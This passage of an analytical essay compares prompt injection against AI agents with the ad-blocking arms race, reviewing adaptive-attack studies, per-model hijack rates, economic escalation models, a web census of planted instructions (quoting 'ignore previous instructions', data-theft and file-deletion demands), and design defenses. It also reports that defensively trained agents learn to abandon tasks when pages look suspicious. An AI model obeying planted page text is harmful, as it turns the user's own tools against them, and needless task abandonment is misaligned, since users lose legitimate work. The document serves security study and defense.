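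They concluded that visual blocking replaces one arms race with another that "likely disfavors ad-blockers". A blocker runs on the user's computer, so a publisher can download a copy and test disguised ads on it with no time limit. The blocker then has to identify ads almost instantly, without missing any or removing real content. Retraining it on known disguises takes far more work than making new ones.

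These were laboratory attacks, and most blockers kept using filter lists, so publishers had little reason to try them. But the attacks undermine the claim that a blocker can rely on seeing what a person sees. Even if the law forces a publisher to show people a label, a program may not recognize it.

Two of the attacks came from ordinary users rather than publishers. In the first, a Facebook user called Jerry posts an altered image that makes the blocker mistake a neighboring post by another user, Tom, for an ad. The blocker then hides Tom's post from everyone who uses the blocker, something Jerry could not do himself.

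The second attack exploited the way Ad-Highlighter checked labels. When it found a link containing the word "Sponsored", it clicked the link to see whether it led to Facebook's page about ads. Tramèr and colleagues posted an ordinary link to a page titled "Sponsored", and Ad-Highlighter tried to follow it. The attack failed only because of an unrelated detail in how Facebook redirects links. Otherwise, any Facebook user could have chosen an address and made other people's browsers visit it.

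### Paid passage through the blocker

Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, offers publishers an alternative to the arms race. Under its Acceptable Ads program, the blocker lets whitelisted ads through by default, though users can still choose to block everything. The ads must avoid pop-ups, dancing animations and autoplaying videos. Most publishers join for free. The largest, with more than 10 million acceptable ad views a month, pay a standard rate of 30%, according to Fortune (2016). Iqbal and colleagues specify that the fee applies to the revenue that whitelisting recovers. A publisher that recovers $1 million would therefore pay $300,000 and keep $700,000, which is more than it would earn from those ads if they stayed blocked but less than if nobody used a blocker.

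Google and Microsoft both enrolled in Eyeo's acceptable ads program, according to Zhu and colleagues. In this kind of settlement, a publisher pays the maker of the blocker and the user sees some of the ads. The model by Storey and colleagues has no state for this outcome. Users get milder advertising and publishers recover part of their revenue, but Eyeo earns money from ads that its product is meant to block. Iqbal and colleagues note lasting concerns about the criteria for acceptable ads and the transparency of the whitelisting process.

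### Axel Springer against Eyeo

Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, tried to end the contest in court, first suing Eyeo under competition law in 2015. In June 2016 a court ruled that ad blocking was legal but that Eyeo could not charge Springer for whitelisting. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in Eyeo's favor in April 2018, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2024). In a separate challenge under cartel law, the same court overturned a Munich ruling for Adblock Plus in October 2019 because questions about cartel law remained open, according to *Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law* (Henrich, 2020).

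Springer turned to copyright law in 2019. When a browser opens a page, it builds a temporary tree of the page's elements and a matching set of style data, and draws the page from both. Adblock Plus changes these structures so that the browser either doesn't fetch an ad or fetches it without displaying it. Springer argued that the structures are part of its computer program and that changing them is therefore an unauthorized adaptation of that program.

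Two Hamburg courts disagreed with Springer. The higher court ruled in August 2023 that the blocker influences how the program runs without changing its substance. But according to *Legal Corner* (2025) by FSFE, a European group that campaigns for free software, the ruling left Springer free to exclude readers who use a blocker. FSFE argues that scripts that detect blockers break EU privacy law when they inspect a visitor's device without consent.

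On July 31, 2025, the Federal Court of Justice set aside part of the Hamburg ruling. The court explained in *Werbeblocker IV* (Bundesgerichtshof, 2025) that judges may sometimes assume a work is protected by copyright and still find no infringement, but only if they have clearly identified the work and the features that earn it protection. The Hamburg court had not done this, and parts of its reasoning were contradictory, so it has to hear the claims about altered copies and adaptation again.

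The ruling neither banned ad blockers nor declared them lawful. Eyeo's *German court decision* attributes the delay to technicalities, while FSFE fears that a win for Springer could affect other extensions that change pages, including privacy tools. Ten years after the first suit, German courts had not given either side a lasting advantage. The litigation had not stopped people from blocking ads either, which fits what Storey and colleagues expected. A ruling against Eyeo would test their stronger claim that no country outside the United States could realistically hold back adoption.

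### Browsers and platforms change the rules

Google earns most of its money from advertising and makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. Chrome used to let an ad blocker examine each request as the browser made it and decide with its own code whether to allow it. Manifest V3, Google's newer set of requirements for extensions, removed that ability from ordinary extensions. A blocker now gives Chrome a limited number of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google said the change would make extensions safer and faster, while the makers of blockers complained that it would make their products weaker and slower to adapt.

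Google began disabling older extensions for ordinary Chrome users in 2024 and finished in 2025. The developer of the popular blocker uBlock Origin offered a less capable version that works under the new rules, and Firefox continued to support the full version. Ad blocking therefore survived, but the browser company controlled the privilege that Storey and colleagues had counted on and could reduce it.

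YouTube, which Google also owns, went further than most publishers in locking out blockers. In 2023 it began warning viewers who used them, and it could stop playback after three videos unless they allowed ads or paid for a subscription. Blocker developers responded by updating their filters frequently. In 2024 YouTube began testing ads inserted into the video stream on its own servers. An ad in the same stream as the video has no separate address for a filter to block, so the blocker has to recognize it from other clues.

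YouTube can lock people out more easily than a newspaper with many rivals can, because viewers can't find most of its videos elsewhere. The subscription is also a form of settlement, in which the viewer rather than the publisher pays to end the conflict.

The four-state model described these moves well. Publishers disguised ads and detected blockers, blockers worked around both, and nobody invented a fundamentally different move. The prediction that users would win was less accurate. Visual blocking proved easy to attack, and the largest browser company reduced the power of extensions. Storey and colleagues correctly saw that a win for users depended on favorable browsers and laws, but they were too optimistic that both conditions would hold. They also gave little attention to payment, which did much to keep the conflict tolerable.

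### When blocking helps publishers

Economists have asked why many publishers tolerate ad blockers they can detect. In *The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers* (2021), Despotakis, Ravi and Srinivasan modeled two competing sites whose visitors differ in how much they dislike ads. Each site can allow blockers, turn away visitors who use them, or charge for pages without ads. Under some conditions, both sites earn more by allowing blockers than they would if blockers didn't exist.

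A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Two news sites share 100 readers, who each open one page. Half of them find an ad mildly annoying, at 1 unit per ad, and half find it very annoying, at 5 units. Readers also prefer one site to the other by anything from nothing to 6 units, spread evenly. Each site chooses the number of ads that earns it the most, given what its rival does. The result is:

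ads per page = strongest preference for a site ÷ average annoyance per ad

Without blockers, the average annoyance is 3 units, so each site shows 6 ÷ 3 = 2 ads and the two sites together sell 200 ad views. A site that added a third ad would lose too many readers to its rival, mostly the ones who hate ads.

Now suppose the readers who hate ads install blockers. They no longer care how many ads a page carries, so the sites compete only for the other 50 readers, whose average annoyance is 1. Each site shows 6 ads, and together they sell 300 views. Publishers earn more, and readers who hate ads see none. The tolerant readers are worse off, because they see three times as many ads as before.

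The gain depends on who does the blocking. If half of the tolerant readers also installed blockers, only 25 people would see the ads, and the total would fall to 150 views. The example also assumes that blocked visits cost the sites nothing and that advertisers pay the same for every view. A publisher with expensive pages or a very high share of visitors using blockers has much more reason to lock those visitors out. The model explains how blocking can stay stable, but it doesn't imply that publishers generally benefit from it.

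### An agent in the blocker's place

Like an ad blocker, an agent acts for the visitor and leaves out much of what the site wanted the visitor to see. Someone who sends an agent to compare ten hotels sees none of the banners on the hotels' pages. The four states also apply to agents, with small changes.

| State | Ad blocking | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sees ads | Content on the site changes what the agent does or reports |
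| 2 | The blocker removes ads unnoticed | The agent does its user's task unnoticed |
| 3 | The site detects the blocker | The site detects the agent, then refuses, charges or misleads it |
| 4 | The blocker disables the detector | The agent gets past the site's test for automated visitors |

The moves in ad blocking also have counterparts with AI agents. A seller whose hidden praise no longer works can rewrite it as an ordinary product description, which returns the contest to state 1. A site owner can add a link that only a machine would follow, which leads to state 3. The agent can then behave more like a human visitor, or learn to recognize the link and avoid it.

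Deterrent content fits this table best, because the site owner and the agent's user want different things from the same page. Hijacking content fits state 1 but fits the others poorly. A criminal who wants an agent to send money doesn't want to keep agents away, and would detect one only to show it a different page from the one people see.

#### Does disclosure law help an agent?

Commercial sites have to label their ads, and a language model can read the word "Sponsored" more easily than Ad-Highlighter could. An agent could therefore give less weight to labeled ads when it compares products. A seller with a known name and assets also has something to lose if a regulator finds that it misled customers.

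The law helps much less with text that only an agent reads. Regulators wrote the disclosure rules for ads that people see, and a hidden sentence in praise of a product carries no label. A regulator might treat such a sentence as deceiving the agent's user. But Storey and colleagues' argument depends on a label that the blocker can find, and criminals ignore disclosure law.

The idea behind perceptual blocking is more useful to agents than the law that inspired it. An agent that read only what a person could see on the page would avoid most hidden instructions. On Saxton's page about bin collections, it would have avoided three of the four instructions that reached the model and read only the open note to AI assistants.

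This would force attackers to write where site owners and visitors might notice, but it wouldn't stop a false review or a slanted product description. An agent that reads screenshots could also be vulnerable to altered images, as the visual blockers were. But its model usually runs on the developer's servers, so an attacker can't download and study it the way Tramèr and colleagues assumed a publisher would study a blocker.

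#### Does an agent keep the blocker's privilege?

An agent also has more power than the page it reads. The page can't switch the agent off or rewrite its program, and the agent can leave at any time. But an attacker doesn't need to take over the program if the page's text can get the model to misuse the agent's powers.

A conventional blocker avoids this problem because its rules come from a list that the page can't edit, so writing "stop blocking ads" on the page would have no effect. But an agent can mistake the page's text for its user's request, and the attacker can then use the same privilege that protected the blocker.

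Ad-Highlighter had the same weakness on a small scale, because content from the page could trigger an action. It was safe from Facebook's users while it only looked at posts, but they could exploit it once the word "Sponsored" in a post could make it click a link.

Developers can restore some of the blocker's advantage by putting decisions about actions outside the model. On Saxton's system, a separate program blocks risky tool calls. It works much like a filter list, because no wording on the page can change it. Promotional content can still sway the agent's answer, however.

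Some agent developers have an advantage that the makers of ad blockers lacked, because they build their own browsers, as OpenAI did with Atlas, and don't depend on Google for the power to inspect a page. But the agent doesn't control a site's server, which can count and time requests and require an account. Changing the browser won't falsify the server's records.

### Who can reach a settlement

Ad blocking moved toward settlement where each side could withhold something the other wanted. Publishers could lock their articles and videos. Blockers controlled access to an audience, and Eyeo could grant it for a fee. The parties were known companies that expected to deal with each other again, and a court could hold them to their promises.

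Many websites meet these conditions in dealing with agents. A hotel wants agents to visit because they may bring bookings, so its main dispute with them is over how they rank it. A newspaper funded by advertising loses a reader's attention whenever an agent reads in the reader's place, so it has a stronger reason to refuse agents or charge them. Under the economic model, it might tolerate agents while only a few ad-averse readers use them, but not once most of its audience does. Some publishers already license their content to AI companies. Such sites will probably reach a version of state 3, in which the site recognizes the agent and lets it in on stated terms.

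A settlement between companies may not serve the user. An agent developer could copy the Acceptable Ads program and charge sellers to let their promotions influence the agent's recommendations. A user can see and ignore an acceptable ad, but may never learn that a payment moved one hotel above another in the agent's answer.

Hijackers meet none of the conditions for a settlement. They have no article to withhold and no customers to lose, and paying them to stop would attract more of them. Tramèr and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study of visual ad blockers, assuming that publishers and ad networks would obey advertising rules and avoid harming users, but that advertisers and people who post content might attack anyone. Only a technical advantage could end the contest with such attackers, and a lasting one is hard for defenders to secure because agents only weakly separate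 page text from instructions.

The ad-blocking precedent therefore fits the contest between agents and legitimate sites that have something to sell or protect. Even there, it applies to the site's owner, not to everything on the site. A hotel may keep to the terms it agreed with an agent developer while a stranger posts a review on the same page instructing the agent to send its user's card details elsewhere.

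## The view that it will keep escalating because defenses fail

People who expect escalation doubt that defenders will ever gain a lasting technical advantage over hijackers. Models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, AI is making new attacks easier to devise, and users are giving agents more tools and more access. They therefore expect defenses to keep failing and the failures to do more damage over time.

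### A weakness without a cure

In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". He thinks there is a good chance of this but doesn't claim to have proved it. The usual remedies are to detect attacks, train the model to put its user's instructions first, and mark outside text as data. These make attacks less likely to work but leave the cause in place, unlike the parameterized queries that made SQL injection rare.

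David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone else tricks into using its special privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will work and plan for what the model could then do. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

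He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Unlike a spammer, the attacker can also save a new wording for a few valuable targets, so filters get few examples of it.

Even if some attacks always work, the harm they do will depend on how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

### How attackers erode a defense

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models that response mathematically for cybersecurity in general. In the model, an attacker's investment in AI makes attacks more potent, even against a target with no defenses. It also weakens the target's defenses, because the attacker works on whichever ones are in the way. If a defender is good at detection, for instance, the attacker invests in evasion. The adversarial discount is the share of a defense's effectiveness that this adaptation removes.

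In simplified notation, the chance of a breach is:

chance of a breach = attack ÷ (attack + resistance)

attack = baseline chance of a breach × potency

resistance = baseline chance of no breach × (1 + strength of the defense)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 20% of the time when neither side uses AI. A defense of strength 4 reduces this to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 5), or about 5%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the potency of attacks, the chance rises to 9%. If it also halves the strength of the defense, the chance rises to 14%. With no defense, the chance would be 33%, so the defender is still better off but has lost much of the benefit.

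Attackers also gain more from eroding a stronger defense, so defensive spending can encourage them to invest. Bono argues that this discount existed long before AI, and that AI increases it by making adaptation easier. Finding a weakness used to take scarce skill, but now it increasingly takes computing power. Defenders can attack their own systems first, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker. Bono expects this to shrink the discount without eliminating it, because an attacker can use a new trick immediately, while a defender who finds it has to build a fix that doesn't break the product.

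Bono compares the two sides with an "arms race ratio": the effect of slightly more attacking AI on the chance of a breach, divided by the effect of slightly more defensive AI. Below 1, the extra investment does more for the defender. At the start of the race, the ratio depends on six quantities:

ratio = potency gain × surfaces^dilution ÷ (effectiveness × signal × (1 + correlation × (surfaces − 1)))

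Surfaces are the separate routes an attack can take, which for an agent might include email, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations. The potency gain and effectiveness measure what each side gets from its first investment in AI. Signal is the breadth of the defender's information about attacks. Dilution, from 0 to 1, is how thinly the defender's capacity to use that information is spread as the number of surfaces grows. Correlation, also from 0 to 1, is the degree to which evidence from one surface helps detect attacks on the others.

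The following invented example sets the potency gain at 1, effectiveness times signal at 2, and dilution at 1.

| Surfaces | Correlation | Ratio | Side that gains more from extra AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 0.5 | Defender |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Attacker |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 | Defender, slightly |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | Defender |

Bono's main result, in the last row, is that the number of surfaces no longer matters when the defender uses evidence from every surface to protect all the others. An agent developer that finds a new trick in an email and uses that evidence to protect the same agent on the web has an advantage similar to a large mail provider's.

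In the model, both sides' investments settle at a steady state rather than escalating endlessly, and they reach the same one wherever they start, provided that adaptation doesn't erode defenses too abruptly and there is only one equilibrium. That steady state can still involve heavy spending and frequent breaches. The result also assumes fixed conditions, and Bono treats the attacker's potency as a product of AI progress that the defender can't control. The escalation view therefore holds only if the steady state itself keeps getting worse, as better AI models make attacks more potent and agents acquire more attack surfaces.

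### When a defense is good enough to deter

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated testing and repair give enough protection. They assume that testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If the number of possible attacks is finite, the defender eventually blocks them all. If that number keeps growing, for example because agents read longer texts, the defender eventually blocks any particular attack, but another may always be open.

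The speed depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose 1,000 attacks belong to 10 families of equal size, and each test finds one of the 1,000 at random. Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of about 7,500 tests to block the attacks one by one, but only about 29 if each repair blocks a whole family. The endless rewording that worries David C matters much less if developers can block a trick in all its wordings.

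Majumdar and Chavan then turn to cost, using a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The defender chooses how quickly to find weaknesses and how quickly to repair them after a breach. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching for an exploit, meaning an attack that works. Searching doesn't pay when:

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of an exploit × search productivity ÷ cost of search

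The defender can therefore deter attackers without being perfect. Fixing breaches faster also helps, because an exploit that works only briefly is worth less to attackers.

In one numerical case, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that an exploit works. Search productivity is 1, and the defender's discovery and repair rates both start at 1. When a unit of search effort costs the attacker 0.6, the product of the two rates must reach about 6.7 to deter attacks. The defender does best by spending 2.58 to reach that threshold, which stops the attacks.

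If the cost of search falls to 0.25, the threshold rises to 16. Reaching that threshold would cost the defender about 5, while partial protection and the remaining breaches would together cost about 3.7. The defender is therefore better off accepting a 58% chance of a breach and repairing the damage quickly.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't evidence of whether real attackers are near such a threshold. But the case shows how cheaper attacks could end deterrence even if the defender's tools got no worse. The model's optimistic result also depends on repairs that last, whereas in Bono's account attackers wear defenses down.

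### Experiments with adaptive attackers

Experiments suggest that many defenses stop only the attacks their developers had in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

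Two of the defenses help a model keep track of its user's request by marking trusted text or repeating the request after the outside text. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who found hundreds of successful attacks on these defenses.

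Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether a defense could be broken at all. That is a sensible test of security, but a forecast of crime also has to consider what an attack costs. They also tested each defense separately, while a product can combine several.

Later experiments limited the number of tries, and the attackers still often succeeded. *IterInject* (2026) tested a program that revised failed attacks against four Chinese models. The program succeeded in 635 of 992 cases, and its successful attacks took about three versions on average. Its success rate ranged from 35% to 96% depending on the model.

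*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, with up to 64 attack attempts on each. Attacks copied unchanged from real websites worked on at most 4% of the tasks, but revised versions worked on far more. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked.

| Model behind the agent | All tasks | Attacks on the agent's answer | Attacks that required an action |
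|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The attackers could mislead every agent more easily than they could make it act, and the gap was widest for the two most resistant models. They found a working attack against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks. Unlike most criminals, they had the advantage of being able to review what the agent had done in each failed attempt.

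A separate comparison by Chen and colleagues helps explain the failures by showing that models can detect an attack when asked to and still follow it during a task. They asked 15 models to look for planted instructions in a page, then gave the same models a task on that page. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed the planted instructions, it had recognized them as an attack when asked to look.

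This suggests running a detector before the agent reads the page. But GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model in the comparison, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. An agent that read 20 clean pages a day would lose about three to false alarms. Two small detectors that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose had false alarm rates of 1% to 7%.

Researchers increasingly consider adaptive attacks necessary for testing. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends them because new weaknesses can appear even in systems that resist known attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. People also remain effective attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition with British and American government institutes and several AI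 developers. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing and succeeded against every model.

### When a larger training set gives a weaker agent

OpenAI trains its agent on the attacks its testers find, so it matters whether finding more attacks produces a better defense. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and two small language models. The study ran both attackers on 560 practice tasks, trained copies of each model on the attacks that worked, and then tested the copies with unfamiliar attacks.

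PISmith found 7,132 attacks that worked against one of the models, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of attacks, rewarding it for completing the user's task and ignoring the planted one. In the worst of three tests, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 47.5% of tasks, but the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set in only 27.5%.

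Both copies had received training, so this doesn't mean that training is worse than none. The larger set produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons, but each test had only 40 tasks. The 20-percentage-point difference was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three differences were only one or two tasks each. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers had also picked tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected model. The experiment is good evidence that a larger set isn't always better, but it only weakly supports the claim that larger sets are usually worse.

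The researchers attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, it can keep earning its reward by rewording it. The agent then trains on thousands of attacks from only a few families. To counter this, they gave their own attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that used new techniques. They also trained the agent to consider whether each action served its user's request. Attackers with about 250 tries per task then succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, across three models.

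The new method also avoided much of the usual loss of usefulness. Before any training, the first model completed 62% of tasks when no attack was present. Training on the older attackers' examples reduced this to between 49% and 61%, depending on the attacks and the training method. The second model's rate fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. This is probably because agents learn to abandon a task whenever a page looks suspicious. With the new method, the first model completed 65% of these tasks, slightly more than before training.

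This is some of the better evidence against the escalation view, because the training also worked against attacks the agents hadn't seen. But the models and the test were small, and the result needs to be repeated with commercial agents.

### Scores for the newest models

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), so about one attack in 35 worked. Five months earlier, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reported that attacks succeeded about 10% to 13% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 56% against Gemini 3 Pro and 58% to 59% against GPT-5.4.

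Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon appears much harder to attack. PromptArmor, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on that model. If so, the model resisted every other known benchmark but isn't immune.

These scores don't give a reliable ranking, because the tests differ in their tasks and attackers. In an example from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan replays 85 recorded agent tasks on a new model, using an automated attacker it trained against Claude models. A different model may behave unexpectedly in the replay, and the attacker may be less effective against it. A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's incompetence. In the DTap tests, one open model did better than the GPT models partly because it often missed the hostile text.

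A success rate per attempt also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 10 attempts would give a 25% chance of at least one success, and 50 would give 77%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack may resist similar ones, but attackers learn from their failures.

An attacker can practice on their own account and publish only the version that works, so victims never see the failed attempts. But practice can leave traces. David C recommends that developers watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker early.

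Chen and colleagues didn't run their adaptive attacks against the newest models in their study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 may therefore overstate the weakness of current agents. But adapted attacks succeeded so much more often than fixed ones against all seven models that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of safety.

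### Designs that limit what a fooled agent can do

The best reply to the escalation view is that attackers will sometimes fool the AI model, but software outside it can still limit what happens next. This could matter in a long contest. In Nagaraj and Lee's model (*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, 2026), defenders must improve detection every time attackers improve, but an agent that has lost a dangerous capability can't misuse it, however skilled the attacker becomes. Their model covers the financial system and uses illustrative numbers, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that has no means of sending money.

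One approach keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, which sees only the user's request and sets out the steps in advance. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the facts the plan calls for, such as a price or a date. Ordinary software then carries out the steps. A planted instruction can make one of the facts false, but it can't add a step to the plan. David C calls work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on preventing harm through design.

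Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. Comparing the prices of ten hotels suits a fixed plan, but research often doesn't, because what the agent finds on one page determines where it should look next. A request to "do what the landlord's email asks" is even harder, since the planner can't know the steps without reading the email. False facts can also be dangerous. If the plan is to pay an invoice and an attacker changes the account number, the agent will follow the plan and pay the wrong person.

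Another approach restricts the agent's tools according to what it has read. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email can't either. Saxton's program, which blocks risky tools after an agent reads a page, works in much the same way. Under this rule, an agent can summarize a new customer's inquiry or read an invoice, but the user has to send the reply or make the payment.

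Asking the user for confirmation preserves more of the agent's abilities, but someone must be available to answer, so the agent can't finish a sensitive job overnight. The request must also show the action itself, such as the exact recipient and amount of a payment, because a fooled agent's description may mislead the user. Confirmation works best when developers require it only for a few actions that are hard to undo.

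Like Saxton's program, these designs can't ensure an honest answer. Chen and colleagues' attackers also found it easier to change an agent's answer than to make it act, so limits on an agent's tools protect much better against theft than against bad advice.

### More attempts and higher stakes

A lower success rate reduces total losses only if it outweighs any growth in the number of attacks and the loss from each success. Suppose a better model reduces the success rate from 30% to 3%, but agents face 20 times as many attacks and each success causes twice the loss. Total losses would quadruple. To keep them level, the success rate would have to fall to 0.75%.

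There are good reasons to expect agents to be more exposed to attacks. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that an attacker who poisons a shared page or document once can affect many agents without further effort. Even with a moderate success rate, the number of successful attacks grows as people use agents more. Many agents also depend on the same few models. Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents can't spread this risk, because an attack on a weakness in the shared model can affect them all. Using different models would help, though the attackers in Chen and colleagues' study found ways to hijack all seven models tested on more than a quarter of the tasks.

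Improvements in resistance have been uneven. In the DTap tests, attackers succeeded about 65% of the time against GPT-5.2 and about 58% against its successor, GPT-5.4. Modest growth in use would cancel out that reduction. The scores for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon suggest faster progress since then, but they come from different tests.

Lower attack success rates alone will therefore probably not offset a large increase in the use and powers of agents. Limits on those powers could make up the difference, because they reduce the loss from each successful attack and keep working when attackers improve. The escalation view is most convincing for agents that read untrusted text and can send money or private data without approval. For agents with narrow powers, attacks could continue indefinitely without losses growing much.

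The number of serious attempts is the hardest part to predict, because laboratory tests measure only what a determined attacker can do.

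## How much content aimed at agents is on the web, and who writes it

In 2026 several teams looked for real attempts to manipulate AI agents, mostly by searching copies of the public web for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found such text on very few pages. Site owners wrote most of it, usually to annoy, identify or turn away automated visitors, and only a tiny part was meant to obtain money or data. There are signs that theft attempts are increasing, however, and some of them arrive by email, which these searches don't cover.

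### The largest count

Khodayari and colleagues did the largest count. They took most of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages every month, and processed about half of its October 2025 edition. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 telltale phrases from earlier research and reports of attacks, including variants with different verbs and nouns, and searched every page for them.

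Tutorials and news stories quote the same phrases that injections use, so two reviewers grouped similar phrase matches from Common Crawl and judged whether each one addressed a machine or only discussed the subject. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. By comparison, almost half of all email is spam.

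The study's total is higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, because it also includes results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no website links to. Khodayari and colleagues retrieved only results that contained one of their phrases, so this part of the data can't show how common such text is.

It also distorts the number of hosts, since Censys alone supplied 1,700 of them. An instruction to return one fixed string indefinitely appeared on 1,018 hosts, and almost the same number used a particular nonstandard HTTP header (technical information that a server sends ahead of a page). A single operator or a shared piece of software could therefore account for half the hosts in the study.

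HTTP headers contained 51.2% of the injections. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) cautions that this share is for the combined collection and that much of the header text is dull. Khodayari and colleagues also accepted every header match without checking it by hand, reasoning that such a phrase has no ordinary purpose there.

Most of the text is copied. The 15,387 injections come from 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a demand for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Some sites repeat the same sentence on hundreds of pages, and one host had 2,180 injections. A count of injections therefore depends heavily on the size of a few sites.

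Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on those ranked below 100,000. Job boards and shopping sites had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking, while banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

### What the writers want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

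| Aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 | Do some unrelated task |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
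| Data theft | 13 | 10 | 10 | Reveal secret keys |

Text for data protection and bot identification is deterrent content, and so is some of the disruptive text. One disruptive example follows the demand for random numbers with a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its writer was evidently a site owner angry at scrapers. Other disruptive text could be a prank, such as a request to print "cabbage" five million times.

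Promotional content is less common, and over a third of it comes from one site, where 540 pages carried instructions for AI readers to treat the site as the authoritative source and cite it. Demands for positive reviews were spread more widely, across 85 hosts. Only 48 injections, on 23 hosts, promoted a job candidate, but a web search would miss most CVs because people usually send them directly to employers.

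Hijacking content is rarer still, at about 1% of the total. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the developer's standing instructions and four targeted secrets such as keys. Another 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as deleting files or a database. Some of the hijacking attempts look like jokes, such as an instruction to email the model's prompt data along with a limerick about cheese.

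The site's own operator placed about 80% of the injections this search found. Most of the others were in material that a platform publishes for someone else, such as a job advertisement. Comments and other user posts, where strangers can plant text on a trusted site, are a serious problem for filters but accounted for only 1.4%. Most of the injections seem to be aimed at crawlers and scrapers that collect pages in bulk, rather than at agents doing a task for one person.

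### How long it stays online

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% of those from six months earlier, and 66% of those from twelve months earlier.

These figures overstate how long a typical injection lasts, because they leave out any that appeared and vanished before October 2025. In January 2026, the researchers revisited pages that had injections in their ordinary HTML and found that about 34% of those injections were gone. Some had been in job listings that had since closed or forms that had changed.

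In the archive, at least 5,672 of the 9,681 pages checked already had an injection a year earlier. The number of pages with injections therefore grew by at most about 70% over that year, and by less if owners removed injections from other pages.

### Do models obey it?

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different injections at random from this collection for their 5,200 trials with page summaries. Compliance depended on the type of model and the format of the page.

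| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Warned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
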